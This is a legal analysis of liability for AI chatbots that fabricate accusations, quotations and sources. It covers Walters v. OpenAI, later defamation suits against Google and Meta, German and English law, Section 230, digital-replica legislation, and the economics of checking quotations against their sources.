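In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist who covers guns, was researching a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against Washington State's attorney general. When he pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT, he got an accurate summary. He then gave it a link to the document, and ChatGPT replied that it could not open links. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), he kept trying, and ChatGPT produced a summary in which Mark Walters, identified as the foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer, was accused of embezzlement.

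Walters is a radio host who calls himself "the loudest voice in America fighting for gun rights". He was a media spokesman for the foundation, never its treasurer, and the real case had nothing to do with him. According to Walters's brief in the Gwinnett County Superior Court (2025), the imaginary complaint had Alan Gottlieb, the foundation's founder, suing him. Riehl sat on the foundation's board and found the story odd. The ABA Journal reports that he confirmed it was false within about an hour and a half and never published it.

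### Why OpenAI won

Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and got past a motion to dismiss. On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment on three grounds, each sufficient on its own.

Under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if a reader could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts. Cason asked how a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have understood ChatGPT's answer. ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not open the document, and the lawsuit was more recent than its training data. OpenAI's terms, as quoted by the AEI, a Washington think tank, warned users not to rely on output as "a sole source of truth". Riehl also knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes made things up. Cason concluded that Riehl could not have taken the accusation as fact without checking it.

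A private person suing for defamation usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the publisher took less care than a reasonable publisher would. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful AI developer does, and he did not rebut an expert who testified that OpenAI led the industry in reducing such errors. He argued that it was negligent to release a product known to invent things. Judge Cason replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however careful it had been. She also held that Walters was a public figure on gun rights, so he had to prove actual malice, and he had no evidence of that either.

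**Damages.** Walters admitted under questioning that the answer had not harmed him and that he was not seeking compensation for actual harm. He could not get punitive damages, partly because he had not first asked for a correction, as Georgia requires.

In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Eric Goldman thinks *Walters* was too weak a case to offer much guidance. He points out that if general warnings are enough to defeat a claim, defamation suits over chatbot errors cannot succeed. He adds that OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the industry standard against which a court would judge it.

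Someone suing over a fabricated quotation would face the same three obstacles, and damages may be the hardest to overcome. Even a plaintiff who, unlike Walters, hasn't admitted that she suffered no damages must usually find someone who read the quotation and thought less of her. If the quotation is mild or sensible, the claim fails before that point because the quotation isn't defamatory.

The scientist has a stronger argument than Walters on defamatory meaning. The gardener who asked about charcoal had no document to check the scientist's words against and received no warning about that particular answer. Readers also expect more accuracy from a quotation than from a summary. But the gardener had presumably accepted terms of use much like Riehl's, and a judge who treated those terms as decisive would rule for the company.

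She could do more to prove fault than Walters did. If a product retrieved an article and put quotation marks around words the article does not contain, an expert could tell a jury that a careful developer would have caught the error with a text comparison like the one Zhang and colleagues ran. The evidence would be weaker if the model answered from memory, because there would be no article to compare, though the developer could still have made the model less likely to use quotation marks. A public figure would also have to prove that somebody at the company knew or strongly suspected that the words were false.

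### Starbuck, Wolf River and the effect of a complaint

Later plaintiffs have tried to supply that proof by complaining to the company before suing. Robby Starbuck, an American activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Meta in 2025 after its chatbot falsely placed him at the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* says the parties settled that August, and that Meta reportedly agreed to hire him as a consultant on political bias in its AI. No court ruled on whether ignoring his complaints was enough to make Meta liable.

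In October 2025 Starbuck sued Google in Delaware over 22 statements, including that he had sexually abused a minor and shot a man in the leg. He says Google's AI backed its claims with invented sources. If those sources carried the names of real news organisations, the organisations were also victims of misattribution, but only Starbuck has a strong defamation claim.

On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). She distinguished *Walters*, in which the plaintiff had gathered no evidence of knowledge and had lost only after discovery. Starbuck alleges that he wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements appeared. He will eventually have to prove that the individuals responsible acted with actual malice, and the judge accepted that his letters might have reached them. She declined to consider Google's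 disclaimers because nothing before her showed what they said or which users saw them.

This ruling was easier to win than those in the Cohere and Lovo cases because Delaware requires only that success be conceivable, while federal courts require that it be plausible. Under that standard, Adams accepted Starbuck's allegations that Google's chatbot had told him that 2,843,917 people had received falsehoods about him and that Google had deliberately engineered a bias against him. Google objected that Starbuck wanted the court to believe the AI on these points and nothing else. The objection is fair, since both statements may be as fictional as the criminal record, and Starbuck will need Google's logs to show otherwise. Google also conceded, for the purposes of the motion, that AI output can be defamatory, so the judge did not decide that question.

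Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has better evidence of harm. It sued Google in March 2025 because an AI Overview had falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive practices, citing sources that did not support the statement. Quinn Emanuel reports that customers cancelled contracts worth hundreds of thousands of dollars and that the company claims between $110 million and $210 million. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts, and it was still at the pre-trial stage when Quinn Emanuel wrote. If the courts treat Wolf River as a private figure, it may need to prove only negligence.

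James Keene, whose work as an FBI informant inspired the television series *Black Bird*, is suing Google for defamation over an overview that said he was serving a life sentence "according to Wikipedia". He also alleges misattribution, saying that the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. A federal judge in Chicago let part of his case continue in September 2026. Google had argued that its overviews were not statements of fact because a notice warned of possible mistakes, but the judge found that the parties disputed whether the notice had appeared. Keene amended his complaint on 14 October to add statements from as late as 28 September, more than a year after Google had privately apologised to him, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

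A complaint is less useful to someone a model has misquoted. It notifies the company of one false sentence, but the model may produce a different one next time, and the company could say it didn't know about that one. A cautious company can stop its product from discussing the person at all, as OpenAI has done with a few names.

### Rulings in Germany

German courts have moved faster, partly because a claimant there can get an order stopping a false statement without proving fault. In September 2025 a Hamburg court issued an interim order against xAI after its chatbot Grok falsely claimed that taxpayers funded Campact, a campaigning organisation.

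In 2026 a Munich court ruled against Google over its AI Overviews. Google's autocomplete suggested adding the word "scam" to searches for the publisher Verlagshaus24 or its subsidiary GeraMond, and the overview for those searches began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices. It had confused the publishers with other companies, according to *Google found responsible for AI generated search results*. The court ordered Google to remove the statements or pay a fine.

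Google argued that the content was not its own. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the court disagreed because the overviews made "independent, new, and substantive statements" instead of listing links. Google lost despite a notice to users to verify the information. *Google to challenge German ruling* (Foo, 2026) reports that the company said on 12 June that it would appeal, so the decision may not stand.

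### Serious harm and the publisher in English law

English libel law doesn't generally require fault. In Hulton v Jones (1910), a newspaper had made up a churchwarden called Artemus Jones and described him in Dieppe with a woman who was not his wife. A real barrister named Artemus Jones won £1,750, although the paper said it had never meant him. An AI company would be similarly unlikely to escape liability by proving that its software had invented a scandal by accident.

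The obstacle is that, since the Defamation Act 2013, a claimant must show that the statement has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to her reputation. For a company, that means serious financial loss. In Lachaux v Independent Print (2019), the Supreme Court held that this depends on the words' actual effect and who read them, not just on how bad they sound. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects that a claimant like Walters would struggle, because the only reader didn't believe the accusation. The gardener probably did believe the soil scientist's supposed remarks, but one gardener's opinion is unlikely to do her serious harm, whereas the opinion of a department head about to hire her might.

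It's also unclear who publishes a chatbot's answer. In Metropolitan International Schools v Designtechnica (2009), the High Court held that Google did not publish a defamatory search snippet, because software had assembled it from someone else's page with no human input. An AI company would argue the same about its answers, but the snippet's words, unlike an invented quotation, came from an outside author. In Tamiz v Google (2013), the Court of Appeal thought Google might become responsible for comments on its blogging service if it left them up after a complaint. On either approach, a company that keeps supplying the same false quotation after a complaint is in a weak position. A user who posts the quotation elsewhere is plainly a publisher, and trusting the software is no defence to libel.

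### Section 230

American websites usually defend against defamation claims with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider", so someone libelled in a Facebook post can sue its author but not Facebook. The Act defines a content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information.

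An AI company seems to meet that definition when its model composes a sentence. At the 2023 Supreme Court hearing in Gonzalez v. Google, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect text that AI generates. The law firm Quinn Emanuel calls the question unsettled, and Google didn't rely on Section 230 in its motion against Starbuck. The defense would be strongest for an answer that accurately repeats a website's false statement, since someone else supplied that information, and about the weakest for a fabricated quotation, since nobody else wrote it.

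A deployer such as Superhuman might try a different version of the argument, claiming that the companies behind its language models had supplied the experts' names. But Superhuman designed the tool that prompted the models for those names and put them on the comments, so it appears responsible "in part".

Section 230 does not limit "any law pertaining to intellectual property". Trademark law falls within that exception, so an online service cannot use the section to escape a false endorsement claim under the Lanham Act. Federal courts disagree about whether the exception also covers state publicity rights:

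| Decision | Ruling | Effect on a publicity claim |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect 10 v. CCBill (2007), appeals court for the western states | The exception covers only federal intellectual property law | Section 230 can block it |
| Hepp v. Facebook (2021), appeals court for Pennsylvania and neighbouring states | The exception includes state law, and Pennsylvania's publicity right is a form of property | Section 230 does not block it |
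| Ratermann v. Pierre Fabre (2023), trial court in Manhattan | Sections 50 and 51 of the New York Civil Rights Law protect privacy, not property | Section 230 can block it |

In CCBill, the judges feared that websites would otherwise have to obey many different state laws. Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia newsreader, found a security-camera photograph of herself in dating advertisements on Facebook. The judges in her case read "any law" literally and stressed that she could sell her endorsement, which made it resemble a trademark. They said their decision did not settle the question for other states' publicity laws.

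The disagreement matters most for platforms that carry fakes made by others. If a seller lists an AI-written book under Jane Friedman's name, the listing is the seller's information, so Amazon can invoke Section 230 against a defamation claim anywhere in the country. That defence should also work against a publicity claim in the Ninth Circuit, but it might fail in the Third.

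## New laws on digital replicas and what they leave out

Congress could settle that disagreement, at least for voices and faces. The NO FAKES Act, a bill now before the Senate, would give everyone a federal right over digital replicas of themselves, meaning realistic computer-made imitations of their voice or appearance. It would class the right as intellectual property for the purposes of Section 230, so platforms could not use that section as a defense. Tennessee already has a similar law and Denmark's government has proposed one, while the UK government has only asked for views. These measures are aimed at cloned singing voices and faked videos, and do very little for someone a chatbot misquotes in writing.

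### Where the four measures stand

Senators Chris Coons and Marsha Blackburn introduced the current version of NO FAKES in May 2026, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026). On 30 September Blackburn tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which skips the formal vote but lets a single senator block a bill. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that Ted Cruz objected, although he had voted for the bill in committee. If the bill has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

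Tennessee's ELVIS Act (the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act) has been in force since 1 July 2024. It extended a 1984 statute on the commercial use of people's names and pictures to cover voices, and added a rule for makers of cloning tools.

In Denmark, a broad group of political parties agreed in June 2025 to add protection against digital imitations to the Copyright Act. The government's drafts set a starting date of 31 March 2026 and later 1 July, but both dates passed without a law. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, brought the bill forward in October and hopes it will take effect at the turn of the year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). Parliament still had to approve it at that point, according to The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026).

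No UK statute creates a right of this kind. In a consultation on copyright and AI that closed in February 2025, the government asked whether people have enough control over their likeness and voice. *Personality rights in the UK*, by the international law firm CMS, explains that the government made no specific proposal and called a new right a "significant step". The UK so far has no clauses to compare with the other three. The Danish column below is based on the 2025 agreement and draft, with the satire exception taken from the October bill.

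| | NO FAKES Act (US bill) | ELVIS Act (Tennessee) | Danish bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Voice and visual likeness | Name, photograph, likeness and voice, including a simulated voice | Appearance, voice and similar characteristics; also performers' performances |
| Who can sue | The person, heirs and licensees, a child's parents, a singer's record company | The person, heirs, a singer's record company | The person imitated, Danish or foreign |
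| When a toolmaker is liable | The tool is mainly designed or marketed to copy specifically identified people without permission, or has little other commercial use | The tool's primary purpose or function is to produce a person's photograph, voice or likeness without permission | No separate rule, because the bill is aimed at sharing |
| Notice and takedown | Platforms must remove the replica after a valid notice | None | The EU's general system for illegal content |
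| Exempt uses | News, documentary, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, parody, fleeting use | A similar list, as far as the First Amendment protects the use | Satire, parody, political and social criticism, unless it is seriously dangerous misinformation |
| Money | At least $5,000 per work from an individual or $25,000 from a company, or losses plus profits if higher | Losses plus profits, with no minimum | Compensation through the civil courts, with no set amount |

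### What makes a toolmaker liable

Under the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), a company whose product can clone any voice is not liable for its users' clones. It becomes liable if it meets one of the tests in the table and knows, or deliberately avoids knowing, that the people copied did not agree. The marketing test also covers promotion by someone working with the company, if the company knows about it.

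Under these tests, Lovo could have argued that it designed Genny to read scripts aloud in a choice of voices, and that Paul Lehrman, whom it never named, was not "specifically identified". The clips it played to promote Genny would have been harder to defend, because publishing an unauthorised clone breaks the bill's main rule whatever the product is for. The marketing test is a greater risk for Suno, given the musicians' allegations about its paid partners, but Suno could still deny that its songs contain a highly realistic copy of anybody's voice.

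Tennessee's test is looser because it does not require the tool to be aimed at identified people. A plaintiff could argue that a general voice cloner that never checks for consent exists mainly to copy voices without permission. Neither law would cover the model trained on Kim Jung Gi's drawings, because it copied his style, not his face or voice.

A platform's duties begin when it receives a written notice that identifies the person and the material and states a good-faith belief that no exception applies. The platform must then remove the material as soon as feasible. Sites that mainly carry public uploads must also take down later copies that match the removed file's digital fingerprint, a code that identifies one exact file. They do not have to search for other replicas.

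Denmark would rely on the EU's Digital Services Act, under which a host can lose its protection from liability if it learns of illegal content and leaves it up. The Danish Ministry of Culture wants a clear legal basis that anyone can use to get an imitation removed. *Denmark's unique deepfake law* (Olson, 2026) also presents the measure as a takedown tool for individuals.

### A cloned voice reading an advertisement

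Suppose a furniture chain feeds a little-known narrator's old recordings into a voice generator and broadcasts the result in a radio advertisement in Nashville. Under NO FAKES she would have a good claim against the chain. She would not need to be famous or to show that any listener was confused, and telling listeners that AI had generated the voice would not be a defence. If she won, she would receive either $25,000 or her losses plus the chain's profits from the advertisement, whichever was greater.

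The chain might reply that nobody could recognise her. The bill covers only a replica that is "readily identifiable" as a particular person, but it does not say who must be able to identify it. Statements from colleagues, which helped Lehrman at the opening stage of his case, might be enough to meet this test. The Senate committee also added a defence for a purely coincidental resemblance to someone who is not publicly known or whose voice has no commercial value. This defence addresses Judge Oetken's concern about newcomers who happen to sound like an established actor, but it would not help a company that had uploaded her recordings.

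The radio station would be liable only if it knew the voice was an unauthorised clone, or avoided finding out, and it would not be liable if it dropped the advertisement as soon as it knew. The maker of a general-purpose voice generator would probably not be liable.

She would also win in Tennessee, but the law there sets no minimum award, so she might get little more than her usual fee. NO FAKES would preserve both that claim and claims under the New York law that Lehrman used, because it exempts state digital-replica claims that existed on 2 January 2025.

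If the advertisement ran in Denmark, she could demand its removal there too. The draft law extends its general protection to foreign nationals, according to *Danish proposal on digitally generated imitations* (2025), a translation by AEPO-ARTIS, which represents performers' organisations. Compensation might be harder to get. *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes*, by the Swedish law firm Lindahl, explains that performers would get it under copyright rules, but that every victim would have to bring a civil case because the Copyright Act's criminal penalties would not apply.

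England has no image right, so her main claim would be passing off, which would probably fail because few listeners would know her voice. CMS suggests that data protection law might stop the use of her recordings, and that she could get the advertisement withdrawn under the advertising codes, but without damages. It is also unsure whether performers' existing rights cover a synthetic voice.

### An invented quotation credited to a professor

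NO FAKES would not give the soil scientist a claim over her invented quotation about charcoal. The bill covers only highly realistic imitations of a person's voice or appearance in a sound recording, image, audiovisual work or transmission. She could have a claim if the chatbot read its answer aloud in a clone of her voice, but not if it read the same false words in its ordinary voice, even though the gardener would be just as misled about what she thinks.

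Tennessee comes closer because its statute protects names, but only against knowing use for advertising, fundraising or selling. A compost company that printed an invented quotation from her in an advertisement could be liable, and so perhaps could a company that did what Superhuman did with Expert Review. But a chatbot's answer about peat is not an advertisement, and the 2024 amendments that apply beyond advertising, including the rule for toolmakers, do not include names.

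The Danish parties agreed to protect "personal characteristics" such as appearance and voice, and the "etc." that ends their list might cover a distinctive way of moving. Three plain sentences about soil do not realistically imitate anyone, so her chances are poor in Denmark too.

None of the four measures covers the chatbot's quotation, so section 84 is still the nearest thing to a remedy. A new UK personality right might not improve on it. CMS describe personality rights as control over the use of one's name, image and other personal attributes. That sounds broad enough to include the professor, but a right to stop people from using her name without consent would also let her stop them from quoting her accurately, and legislatures are unlikely to give professors that power. Because her complaint is that the quotation is false, a law that helped her would have to be about falsity, as section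 84 is, but without that section's difficulties over a single reader and the defendant's knowledge.

### The argument for a broad personality right

In *Do deepfakes, digital replicas and human digital twins justify personality rights?*, Bosher (2026) makes the fullest recent case for a UK personality right. She proposes a right within copyright law that would arise automatically, could not be waived, and would last for 70 years after death, with exceptions for free expression.

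Her argument starts from three kinds of harm. The first is fraud and disinformation, in cases such as that of the head of a UK-based energy company who transferred €220,000 because of a deepfake. The second is demeaning content. She cites figures that 98% of unauthorised deepfakes online in 2023 were pornographic and that 99% of such material targets women. The third is lost work. In a survey by the performers' union Equity, 93% of audio artists thought AI threatened their employment opportunities. Victims currently have to fit these harms into passing off, intellectual property, defamation or criminal law. With an automatic right, the Nashville narrator would not have to prove goodwill.

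The ban on waivers makes sense for people with little bargaining power. Bosher describes employers building "digital twins" of their staff from tracked work and messages, and points out that an employee who objects could lose their job. If staff could waive the right, many employers would put the waiver in the contract. NO FAKES would instead address this problem by barring living people from transferring their right outright, limiting licences to ten years and requiring them to describe the intended uses.

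Protection for 70 years after death is harder to justify. Criminal penalties and fast removal would do more against fraud and sexual images than a long-lasting right would, and a dead performer cannot lose work, so estates would benefit most. NO FAKES also stops at 70 years, but heirs would lose the right after ten unless they could show that the voice or likeness was still in public use. Bosher's evidence concerns images, video and audio, so it does not particularly support extending the right to written words.

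In the United States, the pressure for digital replica laws comes largely from the entertainment industry. Bryan Lourd, who runs the talent agency CAA, argued in November that existing copyright and licensing principles should extend to AI replicas (Galindo, *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*, 2026). IPWatchdog's *NO FAKES Reintroduced with More Protections for Libraries and Researchers* (2026) lists Disney, the Authors Guild and OpenAI among the supporters of an earlier version of the bill. The current version shields general-purpose tools, which gives OpenAI good reason to favor it.

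### Free speech, parody and small developers

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes the bill. Writing for the group in *Tell Congress*, Trendacosta (2026) says the bill would add "another layer of internet censorship" instead of dealing with the real privacy harms. Cruz asked whether the bill might cover satire from sites such as The Onion, or the AI videos that President Trump shares. Blackburn answered that the bill was aimed at scams that would be illegal offline.

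The bill expressly exempts satire and parody, so an Onion video would probably survive in court. The greater risk is that a platform would remove it before a court could consider it. A platform that removes a video on request keeps its protection from liability, while one that wrongly leaves it up faces at least $25,000. The bill limits this liability for a platform that reasonably believed a video was not a replica, but not for one that reasonably believed a replica was parody.

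The sponsors added a counter-notice procedure in 2026 to protect speech. The Free Speech Coalition's *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)* notes that the person who posted the video must supply a physical signature witnessed by a notary, whereas US copyright law accepts an electronic one. The platform must then wait at least 14 days before restoring the video, and may choose not to restore it. A parody posted and taken down in the last two weeks of an election campaign could therefore not be restored before the vote. Anyone who sends a takedown notice without considering the exceptions in good faith owes at least $25,000, which should discourage some abuse.

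Denmark's exception for satire and criticism has a different weakness. According to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026), it does not cover misinformation that poses serious dangers to others. Platforms would have to judge that danger quickly, and a cautious platform would remove anything doubtful.

The copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz argues that copyright is the wrong framework because it exists to encourage sharing through licences and payment, while the Danish bill is meant to stop sharing. A question to the minister in Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del* (2025), a document of the Danish parliament's culture committee, takes up his point. The objection is fair for someone in a faked sexual video, who has no interest in licensing it, but it matters less to a voice actor, who sells that kind of permission.

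NO FAKES makes no allowance for a defendant's size. A hobbyist who publishes a model of one singer's voice would owe at least $5,000 and a two-person company at least $25,000, and either would normally pay the singer's legal fees as well. They can avoid this liability fairly easily by not building or advertising a product around a particular person without permission. Avoiding it is harder for a small website that hosts other people's uploads, because it needs a registered agent, a takedown process and fingerprinting software. If it has made no good-faith effort to comply, it could owe $5,000 each time it displays a replica, up to $750,000 for a single work. Large platforms already run such systems for copyright, so complying with the bill would cost them much less.

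## Do these claims give developers a reason to prevent misattribution?

Every precaution against misattribution costs money. A company with no legal duty to take one will compare the expense with what false attributions cost it in court. AI companies have so far paid little in damages for false attributions, although several have changed their products.

| Case | Kind of misattribution | Main claim | Defendant's role | What the claimant must prove | Outcome by December 2026 | Change to the product |
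|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noah v Shuba (1991) | Words added to a doctor's own text | False attribution (UK) | Writer, no AI | A work, a false attribution and a listed act such as publication | Noah won modest damages | None recorded |
| Masson v. New Yorker (1991) | Altered quotations | Defamation (US) | Writer and magazine, no AI | Changed meaning, harm to reputation, knowing or reckless falsehood | Masson lost at a second trial | None recorded |
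| Clark v Associated Newspapers (1998) | Parody diary under a politician's name | False attribution, passing off | Newspaper, no AI | Under section 84, that the column named him as author; in passing off, goodwill, likely deception and damage | Clark won | Court barred the column in that form |
| Getty v Stability AI | Publisher's watermark on generated pictures | Trade mark infringement | Developer, sometimes deployer | Use of the mark in trade, likely confusion | Narrow win for Getty | Watermarked pictures apparently filtered from later training data |
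| Advance Local Media v. Cohere | Invented articles under newspapers' names | Trademark infringement | Developer | Valid mark, use in commerce, likely confusion | Survived a motion to dismiss | None reported |
| Lehrman v. Lovo | Cloned voices under invented names | New York Civil Rights Law, contract | Developer and deployer | Use of the voice in New York for trade without written consent | Partly survived a motion to dismiss, then halted by bankruptcy | Lovo said it had removed the voices; the actors say it had not |
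| Angwin v. Superhuman | AI advice under writers' names | Right of publicity | Deployer | Use of the name for trade without consent | No ruling | Feature withdrawn |
| Andersen v. Stability AI (claims against Midjourney) | Artists' names used to promote imitations | False endorsement, trade dress | Developer and deployer | Likely confusion about approval or source | Survived a motion to dismiss | None reported |
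| Isbell and others v. Suno | Songs generated from musicians' names | Right of publicity | Developer and deployer | Use of identity for trade without consent, varying by state | No ruling on the merits | Suno says it converts names into style tags |
| Deloitte Australia's report | Invented books and an invented judicial quotation | None brought | Deployer | Depends on the claim | Partial refund to the government | Report corrected |
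| Walters v. OpenAI | Invented accusation credited to a real lawsuit | Defamation (US) | Developer and deployer | Defamatory meaning, fault, damages | OpenAI won | None reported |

Stability is the only AI company in the table that has lost a ruling on the merits, and that ruling concerned a few pictures. Most of the changes in the last column came before any judge had ruled. Superhuman withdrew Expert Review after a week of bad press, and Stability seems to have cleaned up its training data before the trial. By contrast, the Munich order would make Google change its AI Overviews, unless Google's planned appeal succeeds.

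### A check that costs more than the lawsuits

A profit-maximising company takes a precaution when the precaution costs less than the liability it avoids. US negligence law uses a similar comparison. In United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), Judge Learned Hand weighed the burden of a precaution against the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. The company's calculation differs from Hand's because it includes only the losses the company is made to pay for, rather than everyone's losses.

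A hypothetical chatbot names a real person in a million outputs a day. The other figures are also hypothetical and do not describe any real company.

| Step | Assumption | Daily result |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that name a real person | | 1,000,000 |
| False attributions | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Discoveries by the person named | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |
| Lawsuits | 1 in 50 | 0.002 |
| Successful lawsuits | 20% | 0.0004 |
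| Damages | $50,000 each | $20 |

Liability of $20 a day comes to $7,300 a year. Suppose a check costing a tenth of a cent per output would stop every false attribution. That would pay for a small model to reread an answer of about 750 words, at $1 per million tokens (the word fragments by which AI companies usually charge). At a million outputs a day, the check would cost $365,000 a year, fifty times the liability, so a developer considering only damages would leave it out.

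This chatbot makes 365,000 false attributions a year. Each costs the developer two cents in expected damages, while preventing it would cost a dollar. If the average false attribution does more than a dollar's worth of harm, prevention is justified under Hand's formula but would still lose the developer money. Only one false attribution in 2.5 million ends in an award, so courts would have to award $2.5 million in every successful case to make the developer pay for an average harm of one dollar.

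A larger audience doesn't change the answer, since doubling the number of outputs doubles both the liability and the cost of checking. Legal fees matter much more. American companies usually pay their own lawyers even when they win, and this one would face a new suit about every 16 months. The check would pay for itself if each suit cost $490,000 to defend, which is plausible for a case that goes through discovery, but many cases end sooner. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* reports that most suits over chatbot falsehoods have ended in dismissal or a quiet settlement, often before any substantive ruling. The assumed 20% success rate may therefore overstate how often plaintiffs win in court, though settlements cost money too.

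The assumed error rate may be too low. In the EBU and BBC tests, slightly under one answer in twenty had a significant problem with a quotation. At an error rate of one in twenty, the expected damages would equal the cost of the check. But many of those errors were mild rewordings that nobody would sue over, so a higher assumed error rate should be paired with a lower assumed share of errors that lead to lawsuits.

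The chance that someone discovers a misattribution varies most between products. The soil scientist will probably never learn what a chatbot told one gardener, while a false sentence in a search summary may reach her colleagues within a day. Organised claimants also look for errors. The publishers suing Cohere had investigators type the prompts, and Thompson Coburn's *Cited and Indicted* (2025) suggests that the ruling in their favour may be the first to accept that invented text under a real publisher's name can violate the Lanham Act. If other courts agree, newspapers will pose a much greater legal risk to developers than individual scientists do.

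An average award also obscures rare, very large ones. Wolf River Electric, the solar company, claims at least $110 million from Google, enough to fund the hypothetical check for three centuries. No court has awarded Wolf River anything, but a developer that expected even one such loss in its lifetime would have reason to buy the check, provided it caught that kind of error.

### Three hundred named experts

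A company that builds real names into a feature could owe much more. Suppose 300 people, all able to sue under California's Civil Code section 3344, find their names in a writing tool. At the $750 minimum, the company would owe them $225,000, about thirty times the chatbot's annual damages. These people are also much easier to find, because the feature displays their names to every customer who uses it.

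Damages could exceed the minimum. If a court treated the $2,000 that another AI company had offered one of Grammarly's writers as the market price, actual damages for 300 people would be $600,000, which would replace the minimum. The award could also include profits. According to Angwin's complaint, Grammarly claims revenue of $700 million a year. If her lawyers could trace a thousandth of seven months' revenue to the experts' names, that would be about $408,000 before expenses.

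Plaintiffs do not always use these rules well. In *Miller v. Collectors Universe* (Cal. Ct. App. 2007), the company charged at least $50 for each of the 14,060 authentications that carried Miller's name without his consent, for gross revenue of at least $703,000. His lawyer asked the jury for one dollar of profit on each, and the jury awarded $14,060. Miller also chose not to prove actual damages, although the standard jury instruction includes humiliation, distress and harm to reputation.

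Few lawyers would take a single $750 claim, even with the chance of recovering fees from the other side. A class action combines hundreds of such claims, and Angwin argues in her complaint that individual suits could cost more than they would recover. She alleges that more than $5 million is in dispute, the threshold for bringing this kind of class action in federal court. That would be nearly $16,700 each for 300 people, so her lawyers are presumably counting on profits, punitive damages or a much larger class.

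Bad publicity can cost a developer more than these claims. A Grammarly subscriber pays $144 a year, so losing 1,563 subscribers for a year would cost the company as much as 300 minimum awards. Nobody outside Grammarly knows how many subscribers left over Expert Review, but with an audience the size of Grammarly's, a boycott would not have to be large to reach that number.

Preventing this kind of misattribution costs little. Data Privacy + Security Insider, a legal blog, advises companies to get permission before using a recognisable name to make a feature more credible. At $2,000 a name, permission would have cost $600,000, and a company that expected to pay only the statutory minimum might prefer to risk a lawsuit. But Superhuman could have offered the same suggestions without names. Its chief executive says hardly anyone used the tool, so the lost sales would have been small. In this case,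 the liability is large enough to change a sensible company's decision, even if Angwin has only a moderate chance of winning.

Section 3344 also lets a court order a company to stop using a name, normally within two business days of receiving the order. A company with a fixed list of experts can easily remove a name. Superhuman's language models chose experts separately for each draft, so a company with that design would need to filter out the name to comply.

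The NO FAKES Act would greatly increase companies' potential liability for cloning voices. With its $25,000 minimum for each unauthorised voice clone, a company would owe at least $7.5 million for 300 of them.

### What the precautions achieve

The most obvious precaution is to compare each quotation with its source. In *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, the law professor Eugene Volokh suggests that a careful AI company might have to do this. If it proved impractical, he would have the software use quotation marks only in fiction and hypotheticals, because readers take the marks to mean that the words are real. In many of his own tests, most of the quotations were wrong, though the tests were informal and used 2023 models.

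Some newer models still need checking. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 often failed to copy a quotation accurately. A product built on it could compare each quotation with the source and discard or correct the inaccurate ones, but that comparison wouldn't establish who was speaking. ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with words that were his economy minister's, so a simple search of the article would have found the words and missed the false attribution.

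Comparing a quotation with its source takes very little computing if the product has already fetched the source. The imaginary chatbot's developer could spend two thousandths of a cent per output before the check cost more than the expected damages, and searching a news article for a sentence probably costs less. But $7,300 a year pays for perhaps a few weeks of a programmer's time, and somebody has to handle translations, omitted words and sources that change after publication. When a model answers from memory, there is no fetched article to search, and Volokh's proposal to look for the quotation in the training data would be much more demanding.

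Retrieval makes it easier to get names right, as the test by Berman and colleagues showed, but it also brings a risk of copyright liability. Cohere's Command allegedly copied articles with retrieval on and invented them with it off. Copyright law allows awards of up to $150,000 for each work a company infringes wilfully, while a publisher suing over an invented article has to prove confusion. A developer concerned only with its legal exposure might therefore switch retrieval off and produce more false attributions. Customers who want current information give developers a strong reason to keep it on.

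A model can also decline to attribute words it cannot trace, but to do so it must detect when it lacks the information, and common training and testing methods reward guessing. Volokh suggests having the software automatically recheck answers that seem to allege misconduct. ChatGPT-4 told him that a real law professor had faced plagiarism allegations, then withdrew the claim when he asked for details. A second pass would have caught this error, but a model can repeat its mistake, and rechecking adds delay and expense to every answer it covers.

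The clearest sign of success comes from Stability's later models, in which Getty found no false watermarks after Stability had apparently filtered its training data. This evidence is weaker than a measured error rate because Getty never sampled Stability's own records. Filtering also does not transfer well to text, since Stability could discard watermarked pictures without losing anything its users wanted, but a news assistant cannot learn about politics from articles with all the names removed.

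### When ChatGPT could not say "David Mayer"

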